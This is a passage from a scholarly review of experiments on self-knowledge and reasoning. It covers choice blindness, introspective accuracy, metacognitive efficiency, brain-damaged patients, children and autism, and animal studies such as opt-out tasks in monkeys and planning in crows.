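Psychologists have often found people who do something well but don't know how they do it, or are mistaken about it. These findings count against a self-knowledge requirement only if the task involves higher cognition and the people really lack the relevant self-knowledge. Many of the best-known experiments fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

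### Mistaken reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings side by side in a shop and asked 52 customers which pair was the best. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason. When the experimenters asked whether it could have influenced them, nearly all said no.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used this and similar studies to argue that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher-order cognitive processes. Sometimes people do not know about the stimulus that influenced them, sometimes they do not know that they responded, and sometimes they know about both but not that the stimulus affected the response. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour using general theories about why anyone would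 act that way, so an outsider with the same theories would give much the same explanation.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that a test of awareness must measure awareness of whatever produced the behaviour. The customers' choices were correlated with position but may not have been based on it. Suppose a customer examined the stockings from left to right, compared each pair with the best so far, and favoured the later pair when she could see no difference. Her choice would then depend on a comparison of quality, and she would be right to say that the last pair had seemed better.

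The customer also could not observe the influence of position, because it shows up only in the choices of many customers. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues similarly that sceptical readings of the stocking study rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to reveal. It might reveal to a customer that one pair looked finer to her, but we should not expect it to reveal why.

The customers knew which pair they preferred, so the study shows at most that people can lack one part of self-knowledge, knowing why they hold an attitude. Kornblith and others cite such findings against philosophers who trust reflection, but choosing stockings involves little reasoning.

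### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving wrong reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when the researchers included every later sign of detection.

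Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some people mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had. But others mentioned a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers have replicated the effect with consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

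These results depend on people mentioning the swaps they notice. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people do so by measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs, and the computer then showed them the wrong one in eight of 30 trials. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters later explained the manipulation and asked which trials it had affected, the participants correctly identified 84%, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened during swaps they had not reported at the time.

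Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of those ten said afterwards they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had gone along with this and made up reasons for choices they had not made. So people who give a false explanation don't always believe it.

Petter Johansson had told the British Psychological Society that interviews with his participants ruled out reluctance to speak up. Some of them may have missed the swaps, which were fewer than in Grassi's experiment and used a convincing card trick. Grassi's results were also weaker with faces. In a second experiment, 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils widened in these trials too, but that could happen without them realising anything was wrong.

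People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. This suggests that people sometimes check an outcome against the movement they meant to make rather than what they wanted.

Even if choice blindness is common, it does not show that people can reason without self-knowledge. Someone can prefer one face to another without drawing any inference, and a person who loses track of one choice may still know much about their other attitudes.

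### Accurate reports of complex choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked participants to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and then to report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers calculated the weights that best fitted each person's choices. The average correlation between the reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. In a third study, where people chose films and had to watch a trailer for one of them, it was 0.57.

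People might have worked out their weights from their own choices, as an outsider would. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to a stranger and paid the strangers for accuracy. The strangers' correlations averaged 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so people seemed to have some information about their choices that the strangers lacked. The study also surprised specialists, as 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

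Participants were less accurate at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Some had weighed all the attributes together, while others had used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important one. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their whole method, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and scores on a test of reasoning ability did not predict it. This is some evidence that people can reason equally well with very different amounts of insight into their choices, although the individual measures of accuracy were noisy. Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, so people may know less about choices they make in passing.

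### Arithmetic and decisions without awareness

If people can reason unconsciously, they can presumably do so without thinking about their own beliefs at the time. Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and colleagues claimed in 2012 that people can do arithmetic on sums they cannot see. They showed a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4" to one eye and rapidly changing coloured patterns to the other, which kept the sum out of awareness for up to two seconds. People then read a visible number aloud, and were slightly quicker when it was the answer to a subtraction, but not when it was the answer to an addition.

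Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018 and found only weak evidence of an effect. A direct comparison did not support the claimed difference between subtraction and addition. They also could not tell from people's reaction times whether a given number had matched the hidden sum, which one might expect to be possible if people were solving the sums each time. They judged the evidence inconclusive and cited a failed replication.

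David Shanks identified a further problem in how such studies select participants. Researchers often test whether people can see the hidden stimulus and keep only those who score at chance. Because any short test is imprecise, some people who are partly aware of the stimulus will score at chance by bad luck and remain in the group.

In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues concluded that complex decisions are better left to unconscious thought. They gave people information about four cars, one of which had mostly good features, and then had them spend four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams. When each car had 12 features, people who had solved anagrams chose the best car more often than those who had thought about the choice.

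Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 399 people in 2015 and found no such advantage. They also analysed the earlier studies together and found that the apparent benefit came mainly from studies with small samples. Even a reliable benefit would have another possible explanation. People may form a good impression of the cars while reading about them, and thinking for another four minutes could spoil that impression, while solving anagrams would not.

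Newell and Shanks conclude that theories of decision-making give unconscious influences too large a role. *Is the unconscious, if it exists, a superior decision maker?* (2014) adds that there is no convincing evidence that supposedly unconscious processes make better decisions. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that nobody has shown that an intelligent unconscious exists, but warn against concluding that decisions have no unconscious influences. Sher and Winkielman (2014) think the mind's organisation makes it likely that people will sometimes use information they cannot report.

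This leaves little evidence that people can carry out several steps of reasoning unconsciously, which fits Shea and Frith's suggestion that deliberate reasoning uses conscious representations. But these experiments test people's awareness of sums and cars, not of their own beliefs.

### Experts who attend to their movements

Sian Beilock and colleagues reported in 2002 that experienced golfers putted less accurately when they attended to their swing than when they listened for a particular tone. In another experiment, skilled footballers dribbling a ball between cones with their better foot were slower when they had to keep track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. Novices, and skilled players using their weaker foot, did better when they attended to their movements.

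This suggests that people need to monitor the details of a movement while learning it but not afterward. They might likewise need self-knowledge only while learning to reason.

Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, doubts that expert performance is normally so thoughtless. Footballers rarely need to know which side of the foot touched the ball, so the fact that this question distracts them does not show that all self-monitoring is harmful. Dancers and athletes often report thinking about what they are doing, and may need to do so to improve or cope with unusual conditions.

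Some monitoring also continues without attention. In 2010, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists copy words while a computer secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted errors they had not made. The typists tended to take credit for the corrected words and blame for the inserted errors, but their fingers slowed only after real mistakes.

### Measuring metacognitive efficiency

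To find out whether good thinking requires good self-monitoring, researchers must measure the two separately. This is difficult because people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones better when a task is easy. A measure called metacognitive efficiency corrects for this by comparing how well a person's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones with how well it could at her level of performance.

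Suppose people have to say whether the left or right circle contains more dots. Each display gives them internal evidence for one answer or the other, and this evidence varies from trial to trial even when the dots do not. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* defines d′ as the distance, in standard deviations, between the distributions of evidence for the two kinds of display. A larger d′ means the person can tell the displays apart more easily. Meta-d′ is the d′ that someone with ideal metacognition and the same bias towards left or right would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′.

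Ana has a d′ of 1 and no bias. When the right circle has more dots, her evidence is on average half a standard deviation to the right of the point where she switches answers. Assuming normal distributions, her evidence falls on the correct side 69% of the time. She says she is confident whenever the evidence is more than half a standard deviation from the switching point in either direction. She is confident and correct in 50% of trials, and confident and wrong in 16%. So she is confident in 50/69, or 72%, of her correct answers, and in about 51% of her wrong ones.

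| Person | Right answers | d′ | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Meta-d′ | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 69% | 1 | 72% | 51% | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 69% | 1 | 70% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 84% | 2 | 82% | 42% | 2 | 1 |

Ben gets as many answers right as Ana, but his confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are right. An ideal observer would produce his pattern of confidence with a d′ of only 0.5, so his efficiency is 0.5. Carla's confidence separates right from wrong answers better than Ana's only because she sees the difference between the circles more clearly. Ana and Carla both make ideal use of their evidence, so each has an efficiency of 1. *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* notes that efficiency can exceed 1, for example when people answer under time pressure and then have longer to judge their answers.

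### Good performance with poor monitoring

Stephen Fleming and colleagues showed in 2010 that people who perform equally well can differ considerably in self-monitoring. They asked 32 healthy people which of two displays contained a patch with higher contrast, and adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Participants also rated their confidence. Using a measure that predates meta-d′, the researchers found that some people's ratings tracked their accuracy much better than others'. People whose ratings tracked accuracy better tended to have more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) reviews further evidence that metacognitive accuracy can vary independently of performance.

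Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested whether the anterior prefrontal cortex is necessary for self-monitoring, which a correlation with brain volume does not show. Their paper, *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, compared seven patients with damage there, 11 with damage to the temporal lobe and 19 healthy people. In 200 trials, participants judged which of two circles contained more dots. In another 200, they judged which of two words they had seen on a list. They rated their confidence each time.

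The patients with prefrontal damage had an average efficiency of 0.46 for the dots, compared with 0.84 for the temporal lobe group and 0.88 for the healthy group. The prefrontal patients were as accurate as the others at about the same level of difficulty, and as confident overall. Their efficiency for the words was 1.04, close to ideal. They had lost much of their ability to tell when they had judged the dots correctly, but could still tell when they had remembered a word.

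So people can make perceptual judgments normally while monitoring them poorly. But comparing dots is not reasoning, and an efficiency of 0.46 is well above zero, so some monitoring remained. The patients' IQ tests are more relevant to higher cognition. Those with prefrontal damage averaged 96 on perceptual reasoning, almost the same as the temporal lobe group, although the healthy group averaged 105. With only seven patients, a real difference in reasoning might not have shown up. The prefrontal patients could also have monitored their reasoning normally, since their poor monitoring did not extend even to memory.

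Good self-monitoring may matter more when nobody tells people whether they are right. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* studied 65 people who had to learn which cues went with which stimuli. Those with better metacognitive ability learned more without feedback. Self-monitoring may have helped them learn, but a correlation cannot establish this.

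### Feelings of rightness

In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues studied how people monitor their own reasoning. They asked people for a quick first answer to a reasoning problem and a rating of how right it felt, then let them think for as long as they wanted. When the first answer felt less right, people spent longer reconsidering it and were more likely to change it. Answers that came to mind quickly felt more right, but this feeling was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct.

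This helps explain why many people say that the ball costs ten cents in the bat-and-ball problem. The answer comes easily and feels right, so they stop thinking. But Wim De Neys and colleagues found in 2013 that people who gave this answer were less sure of it than of their answer to a similar problem where the easy answer was correct. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong, but not strongly enough to start again.

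In 2017 Rakefet Ackerman and Thompson extended this idea to the whole process of solving a problem. On their account, people first judge whether a problem seems solvable, then monitor their progress and finally assess their answer. These judgments influence whether they continue, give up or ask for help. Ackerman had earlier found that the longer people work on a problem, the less confident they need to be in an answer to accept it.

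These studies suggest that self-monitoring helps people control their reasoning. But a hard problem may make people both less certain and slower to answer, even if the feeling of uncertainty has no effect of its own. No experiment has removed such feelings entirely while leaving everything else intact, so we do not know how well people could reason without them. As in Koriat's work on memory, a feeling of rightness can affect whether someone keeps thinking even if she forms no thought about her beliefs.

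### Patients who misunderstand themselves

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a split-brain patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

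The right hemisphere had seen the snow, so the shovel was a sensible choice, but the speaking left hemisphere did not know about the snow and found another explanation. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which NEJM Clinician describes as trying to make sense of things even for the wrong reasons. P.S. reasoned quite well from what his left hemisphere had seen, but reached a false conclusion about himself. His case shows that people can mistake an inference about their own reasons for direct knowledge of them. It does not show that either hemisphere reasoned without knowing its own beliefs, because the right hemisphere could not explain itself in speech.

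Other patients are unaware of an illness or disability, a condition called anosognosia. After a stroke, someone may be unable to move her left arm and yet insist that she can. A 2026 review, *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, reports that damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex often accompanies poor awareness of one's cognitive problems. This region is also involved in working memory and flexible thinking, so one injury may impair both insight and reasoning even if neither depends on the other.

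*Thinking about thinking*, an analysis of brain-imaging studies, reports that patients with Alzheimer's disease have problems judging their own memory that are independent of how bad it is. It also reports that in people with schizophrenia, insight into symptoms is related to metacognitive ability even after accounting for executive function, the control of attention and thought. Awareness of a deficit is therefore at least partly separate from general cognitive ability, but most of these patients still know many other things about themselves.

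### Patient R

In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) studied R, a 57-year-old man who had suffered a brain infection in 1980. The infection had destroyed about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, and badly damaged his medial prefrontal cortex. Researchers had proposed that each of these regions was essential to some or all forms of self-awareness. R also had severe amnesia, but his intelligence was normal.

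The researchers secretly put black make-up on R's nose and brought him back to a mirror 15 minutes later. He noticed the mark and wiped it off. He recognised himself in photographs without a mistake, though he recognised only half of the pictures that showed his face without hair or clothes. In another task, he was as accurate as healthy people at judging how much control he had over a moving box. He also discussed his mind fluently in a two-hour interview, where he described himself as a normal person with a bad memory.

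R's self-knowledge was incomplete. He rated himself as introverted, and his ratings hardly changed over a year, but his mother and sister considered him outgoing. His family said his description fitted the man he had been before his illness. Because he could not form lasting new memories, he had probably never learned how much he had changed.

R had also lost his sense of smell, but he thought it was close to normal. He could not identify a lemon while blindfolded. When the researchers took the blindfold off, he said he could smell the lemon and suggested that "sight makes things easier." Another time, a researcher asked what he would say if told he had lost his sense of smell, and he replied that he would not believe it.

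R's case is strong evidence against the view that self-awareness depends on these regions. It is much weaker evidence about whether reasoning depends on self-awareness, since he had a good deal of both. The lemon test showed that R could not correct a belief about himself despite clear evidence against it, yet his general intelligence was normal. So a serious and persistent error about one's own abilities need not disrupt reasoning about other things.

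### Young children and autism

In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet box and let them discover that it contained pencils. They then asked the children what they had thought was in the box before opening it. Many three-year-olds said they had thought it contained pencils, while most five-year-olds remembered their mistake.

The younger children had revised their belief correctly but could not say what it had been. In a comparison task, children saw one object in a toy house before an experimenter replaced it with another. Even children who could not report their own earlier belief could say what had been in the house at first, so their difficulty was not simply a problem with remembering the past.

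These children are evidence that a person can give up a belief without being able to identify it as one she used to hold. They are less clearly evidence against Shoemaker's claim that a person needs to know what she believes while she is revising it. A child might briefly know that she expected sweets and lose this knowledge when she sees the pencils. She can also report what she now thinks is in the box. Seeing the pencils directly contradicts her belief, as the empty drawer does in Fricke's example, so this is one of the simplest kinds of revision.

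Older autistic people might provide a better test, since some of them reason very well. Uta Frith and Francesca Happé suggested in 1999 that if autistic people have difficulty thinking about other people's mental states, they may have similar difficulty with their own. They drew on a small study in which three autistic men each carried a beeper and described what was in their minds whenever it sounded. The man who did worst on tests of understanding other people's beliefs also had the most trouble describing his own experience.

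Three people are too few to support a general conclusion, and people who struggle to describe an experience may be struggling with the task or with language. In 1999 Annette Farrant and colleagues found that autistic children understood and monitored their own memory about as well as other children did. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich used such findings to argue that autistic people can know their own minds even if they find other minds hard to understand.

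The evidence about reasoning is also disputed. Mark Brosnan and colleagues reported in 2016 that autistic people were more inclined to deliberate and less inclined to give intuitive answers. Later work by Emily Taylor, Punit Shah and colleagues found no such difference. Autism is therefore not a clear case of good reasoning with impaired self-knowledge. Many autistic people also describe their beliefs and reasons in detail.

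### Why no case is complete

Researchers have not found anyone who reasons normally but knows nothing about her own mind. The cases here test narrower claims, such as that normal reasoning requires people to know the real causes of their choices, judge their own accuracy well or remember what they used to believe.

One reason is that self-knowledge consists of several abilities, and an injury can remove some while sparing others. R lacked knowledge of his sense of smell but knew that his memory was poor, and the patients with prefrontal damage could judge their memories but not their perceptions. An injury large enough to remove all self-knowledge would probably damage much else. Philippi and colleagues note that people with frontotemporal dementia typically lose self-awareness completely only in the later stages, when the disease has spread widely through the brain.

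A good reasoner without self-knowledge would also be hard to recognise. Most tests ask people what they think or how sure they are, and Shoemaker's self-blind George could answer many of these questions by considering the world rather than himself. Researchers might have to use questions like those of Morris and colleagues, where a stranger sees the same choices between homes and a person can do better only by knowing how she made them. Even failing that test completely would show only that she did not know how she chose, since she could still know what she had chosen and what she believed about the homes.

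## Reasoning and self-monitoring in animals

No patient has provided a clear case of good reasoning without self-monitoring, but an animal of another species might. Such a case would show that a mind can reason well without monitoring its own thinking. Researchers would have to show, from the animal's behaviour alone, both that it reasons and that it does not monitor itself.

### Working out an order

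Someone who learns that Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol can conclude that Ann is taller than Carol. To test whether animals can make such a transitive inference, researchers give five pictures an order, A to E, but show only neighbouring pairs and reward the animal with food for choosing the earlier picture. Then they show B and D together for the first time. B and D were each the right choice in one earlier pair and the wrong choice in another, so the animal cannot succeed just by choosing a picture that has always earned food.

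In the first such study, squirrel monkeys did about as well as four-year-old children. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* reports that at least 20 species have shown some form of the ability. Some researchers suspect a simpler mechanism. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains value transfer theory, which holds that a picture gains some value from the one beside it. B appeared beside A, which always earned food, while D appeared beside C, which earned food only some of the time. B could therefore become more attractive than D even if the animal never worked out the order.

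Associations do seem to explain the behaviour of honey bees. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength* reports that they showed no preference between B and D. But *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* cites another experiment, in which animals still preferred B after extra training on D and E that should have made D more attractive. It adds, though, that more complex reinforcement models fit animals' choices well. Some animals probably do learn the order, but the order is a fact about pictures, and they could use it without knowing anything about themselves.

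### Finding food by exclusion

In the simplest exclusion task, an experimenter hides food under one of two cups, lifts the empty one and lets the animal choose. Many species choose the other cup. They may have inferred that the food must be there, or they may just avoid a cup they saw was empty. *Grey parrots use inferential reasoning based on acoustic cues alone* describes a version in which the experimenter shakes the empty container, which makes no sound. The parrot has to infer from the silence that this container is empty, and then that the food is in the other one, which most species find difficult.

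Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey also objected that an animal that rules out one cup may conclude only that the food might be in the other, not that it must be. A task with four cups can separate these conclusions. The experimenter hides one piece of food in each of two pairs of cups, then shows that one cup is empty. Its partner must contain food, while each cup in the second pair has only an even chance. An animal that merely avoided the empty cup would have no reason to prefer its partner to the other two.

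Irene Pepperberg and colleagues tested a grey parrot called Griffin on the four-cup problem. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, a cardboard barrier divided the cups, and two experimenters each showed him a piece of nut before hiding it behind a screen. Griffin succeeded, and in 2021 Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported that olive baboons could also solve the problem. One parrot is not much evidence about parrots in general, but his success and the baboons' show that the task does not require human language.

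Great apes have often failed tests in which food is hidden among four cups. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* reports that chimpanzees succeeded in a simpler version, where they searched for one piece of food and could then continue or take a smaller piece in plain view. Their choices depended on how many cups might have held the food. This suggests that they can tell a certainty from an even chance, but a chimpanzee could be sensitive to the odds that a cup holds food without thinking of itself as guessing.

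### Planning in corvids

Scrub jays store food where they have learned to expect no breakfast the next morning. This looks like planning, but *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports a later study in which Canada jays did not do the same. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to open a box with a tool. When the box was out of sight, the ravens chose the tool from among other objects and kept it until the box came back.

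Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, used a model that combines two familiar kinds of conditioning to simulate this study and an earlier one on apes. The model reproduced the main patterns in the animals' choices. A tool that regularly leads to food during training becomes valuable in itself, so a raven might take it without thinking about the future.

*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* describes a later experiment that makes this explanation harder to apply. Only four of the nine crows passed the initial training. In the test, these four saw which apparatus an experimenter was setting up, and later chose an object to use on it. Three of them changed their choice to suit the apparatus, so they were not just choosing a favourite tool. A crow might have learned separately that each apparatus goes with a particular tool, but it would still have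 had to remember which apparatus it had seen.

Crows may also plan before they start to move. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* examined trials in which a crow picked up a tool and went to one apparatus without first inspecting another. In one condition, two birds chose correctly in 12 of 14 and 14 of 18 such trials. To do this, they needed to represent the tool and the apparatus, but it is not obvious that they needed to represent their own intentions. DeGrazia's point is that a conscious intention includes recognising it as one's own, but this would apply only if the crows' intentions were conscious, which these experiments do not test.

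### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Shoemaker thought that belief revision requires self-knowledge, and chimpanzees appear to revise their beliefs well. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave chimpanzees a clue about where food was, let them choose a location, and then gave them a clue that favoured the other one. The chimpanzees tended to change their choice when the second clue was stronger than the first and keep it when the second was weaker.

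*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a talk on this work, describes a more demanding test with 22 animals. A chimpanzee chose a location after seeing food there through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, so the chimpanzee might have seen only the picture. In a version with sound, the animal heard a rattle and later saw a stone that could have caused it. Chimpanzees switched to the other location more often after these discoveries than after seeing a clear screen or a leaf, which gave them no reason to doubt the original clue.

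Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence metacognitively, as part of a reflective process. The results are impressive because the stone only removes a reason to think the food is here, without showing that it is somewhere else, so the chimpanzee must have kept some record of what its belief was based on. But that record could be about the rattle and the stone. Like Fricke's tourist, who suspects the calendar and the guidebook, the chimpanzee might reconsider the evidence without representing its belief as a belief.

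Chimpanzees, however, are not a clear case of reasoning without self-monitoring, because they also seem to monitor what they know. When food is in one of several opaque tubes, they look into the tubes more often if they did not see where the experimenter put it.

### Declining a test

Most research on self-monitoring in animals lets them avoid a difficult question. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed two monkeys a picture and, after a delay, asked them to find it among several others. A correct answer earned a favourite food. On some trials, the monkey could decline the test before the test pictures appeared and receive a food it liked less. On others, it had to take the test.

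The monkeys declined tests more often after long delays, when their memories were worse. They were also more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. A rule such as "decline after a long delay" would not explain why they did well on the long-delay tests they accepted. The monkeys also declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture to remember.

J. David Smith and colleagues had used a similar procedure with a dolphin in 1995. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, and a third paddle let him skip to an easier trial. He used the third paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, and often hesitated as he approached the paddles. In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal trained rats to classify bursts of noise as short or long. A rat received six food pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong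 one and three for declining to answer. The rats declined most often when the noise was of medium length, and they did worse on difficult noises when they had to answer than when they could decline.

Crystal (2019) wrote that researchers came to regard Hampton's method as the gold standard because it accounted for simple alternative explanations. The dolphin and the rats could have learned to avoid certain sounds, but Hampton's monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before they saw it. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes another experiment, in which researchers disrupted a monkey's memory by magnetically stimulating its brain. The monkey still declined tests appropriately, although nothing it could see had changed.

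### Two simpler explanations

Associative learning may explain much of this behaviour. A rat that guesses after a noise of medium length averages three pellets, the same as it gets by declining. If it does any worse than that, it can learn to prefer the sure reward. Smith, Beran and colleagues used formal models to show that experiments that directly reward declining encourage this explanation.

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond Stimulus Cues and Reinforcement Signals*, tried to prevent such learning by delaying feedback. Monkeys received their rewards and penalties only after a whole block of trials, and in a different order from their answers. They still avoided difficult trials. But Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that a simple reinforcement-learning model could produce the same behaviour. Subias and colleagues report a consensus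 that low-level association cannot explain all the results from primates. They also note that people may use external cues to judge their own knowledge, so an animal's use of such cues does not prove that it lacks metacognition.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers rejects the associative explanation but also doubts that the monkeys think about their own minds. On his view, beliefs and desires come in different strengths. Suppose a monkey can classify a pattern of dots as sparse or dense, or opt out, and a wrong answer means a boring wait. If it has only a weak belief either way, both answers look risky, and opting out is the most attractive choice. The monkey is uncertain about the dots but does not have to represent that uncertainty. Similarly, Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue in *Comparative Metacognition* that Hampton's monkeys only needed to act one way if they remembered the picture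 and another way if they did not, which requires a memory of the picture but not a belief about that memory.

Capuchin monkeys offer some support for this account. They rarely opted out when a guess had an even chance of being right, and some researchers concluded that capuchins lacked metacognition. When the task had six possible answers, which made guessing much riskier, they began to opt out more appropriately. Their earlier behaviour may therefore have reflected a tolerance for risk. Failing an opt-out test is not enough to show that a species reasons without self-monitoring.

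Brain studies challenge the idea that these animals merely have or lack a memory. Subias and colleagues describe experiments in which temporarily deactivating parts of a monkey's frontal cortex impaired its judgments about its past answers but left its memory intact. In another experiment, the contrast of the pictures affected monkeys' confidence but not their accuracy. Carruthers could reply that estimating risk is a separate process, which can fail or give wrong results while memory works normally. This reply seems reasonable, but a process that estimates whether one's own answer is right is close to what Proust means by metacognition.

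Proust thinks a monkey can feel uncertain without having the concept of a memory. She and Carruthers therefore agree that opting out does not prove that the monkey thinks "I don't remember". They disagree about whether monitoring without such a thought should be called metacognition. Hampton (2019) goes further and says that some metacognition in monkeys appears to involve introspection of private mental states.

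The frontal cortex experiments resemble Fleming's results with prefrontal patients because they impaired confidence judgments without impairing performance. This is evidence that remembering does not depend on accurate self-monitoring. But recognizing a picture involves little reasoning, so the experiments don't show whether a monkey with poor self-monitoring could still work out an order or make a plan.

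### Fish in front of a mirror

The mirror test concerns a different kind of self-awareness, recognising oneself as an object. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off larger fish, could pass it. After seeing a mark on its throat in a mirror, a wrasse scraped its throat on the bottom of the tank.

Critics doubted that the fish recognized themselves. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* objected that their unusual movements in front of the mirror were hard to interpret. Marked fish positioned themselves so that they could have seen the mark in the mirror, but it was hard to tell whether they were looking at themselves, so calling this self-inspection was a generous interpretation. The mark also resembled a parasite, and it might have itched because it was injected under the skin.

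Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) responded with new tests in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*. All 14 fish scraped their throats after receiving a brown mark, but only when they had a mirror. They did not scrape in response to blue or green marks, or after seeing a brown mark on another fish. A deeper injection made them scrape even without a mirror, which suggests that the ordinary mark was not irritating enough to explain the result.

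Kohda's group also tested wrasse with photographs. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* reports that the fish attacked pictures of both themselves and strangers if they had never seen a mirror. After they had used a mirror and passed the mark test, they were much less aggressive to their own picture. This makes it more likely that they had learned what they looked like, but a fish could know its own appearance without knowing that it has beliefs.

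Even if the wrasse do recognise themselves, this is weak evidence about whether they can reason. Macaques usually fail the mirror test without training, yet they choose B over D in transitive inference tests and decline memory tests when they have forgotten the answer. Mirror self-recognition therefore does not seem necessary for transitive inference or for the kind of monitoring that opt-out tests measure.

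### Bermúdez on thinking without words

Bermúdez's claim about inner speech gives a principled reason why animals might reason without self-knowledge. In *The Limits of Thinking Without Words* (2007), he argues that a thinker can think about a thought only by putting it into a sentence in a public language. An animal without language could therefore think about food and cups, but not about its own belief that the food is under a particular cup.

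Bermúdez allows that animals may reason with simpler versions of "not" and "if". For example, an animal can treat a cup's being empty as the opposite of its containing food, and expect that if one cup is empty, the food will be in the other. But he thinks real logical concepts also require language. The results from Griffin and the baboons count somewhat against this part of his view, since their choices fit the full inference from "one or the other" and "not this one". He could answer that they used the simpler versions to keep track of each pair of cups.

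*In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts* (2007) objects that Bermúdez's argument against thoughts about thoughts rests on an implausible empirical assumption, and that a parallel argument would also rule out the simpler reasoning he allows animals to have. If this is right, he may be wrong about the limits of animal thought, and an animal might have some thoughts about its own mind even without sentences to express them.

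### Why the capacities might occur together

Reasoning and explicit self-knowledge could occur together in humans for several reasons, even if neither requires the other. Carruthers thinks people know their own minds by applying to themselves an ability that evolved for understanding others. He and Williams point out that this ability, mindreading, develops early and is apparently universal, whereas people learn to judge their own knowledge late, in ways that vary between cultures, and are not very good at it. They argue that if such judgments had helped our ancestors learn and make decisions since before humans and monkeys diverged, natural selection should have made us better at them. However, Morris and colleagues obtained accurate reports from people about their choices between homes, which suggests that people are not always so bad at this.

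Carruthers predicted in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* that people who are poor at representing mental states should still opt out sensibly. Toby Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and others tested this in 2019 by comparing autistic and non-autistic adults. The autistic group did as well as the others on an opt-out task modelled on those for animals, but they were worse at saying how confident they were. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups. Scores on mindreading tests predicted confidence judgments but not opting out. This supports a link between explicit self-knowledge and mindreading, although the two tasks could also draw on separate kinds of metacognition.

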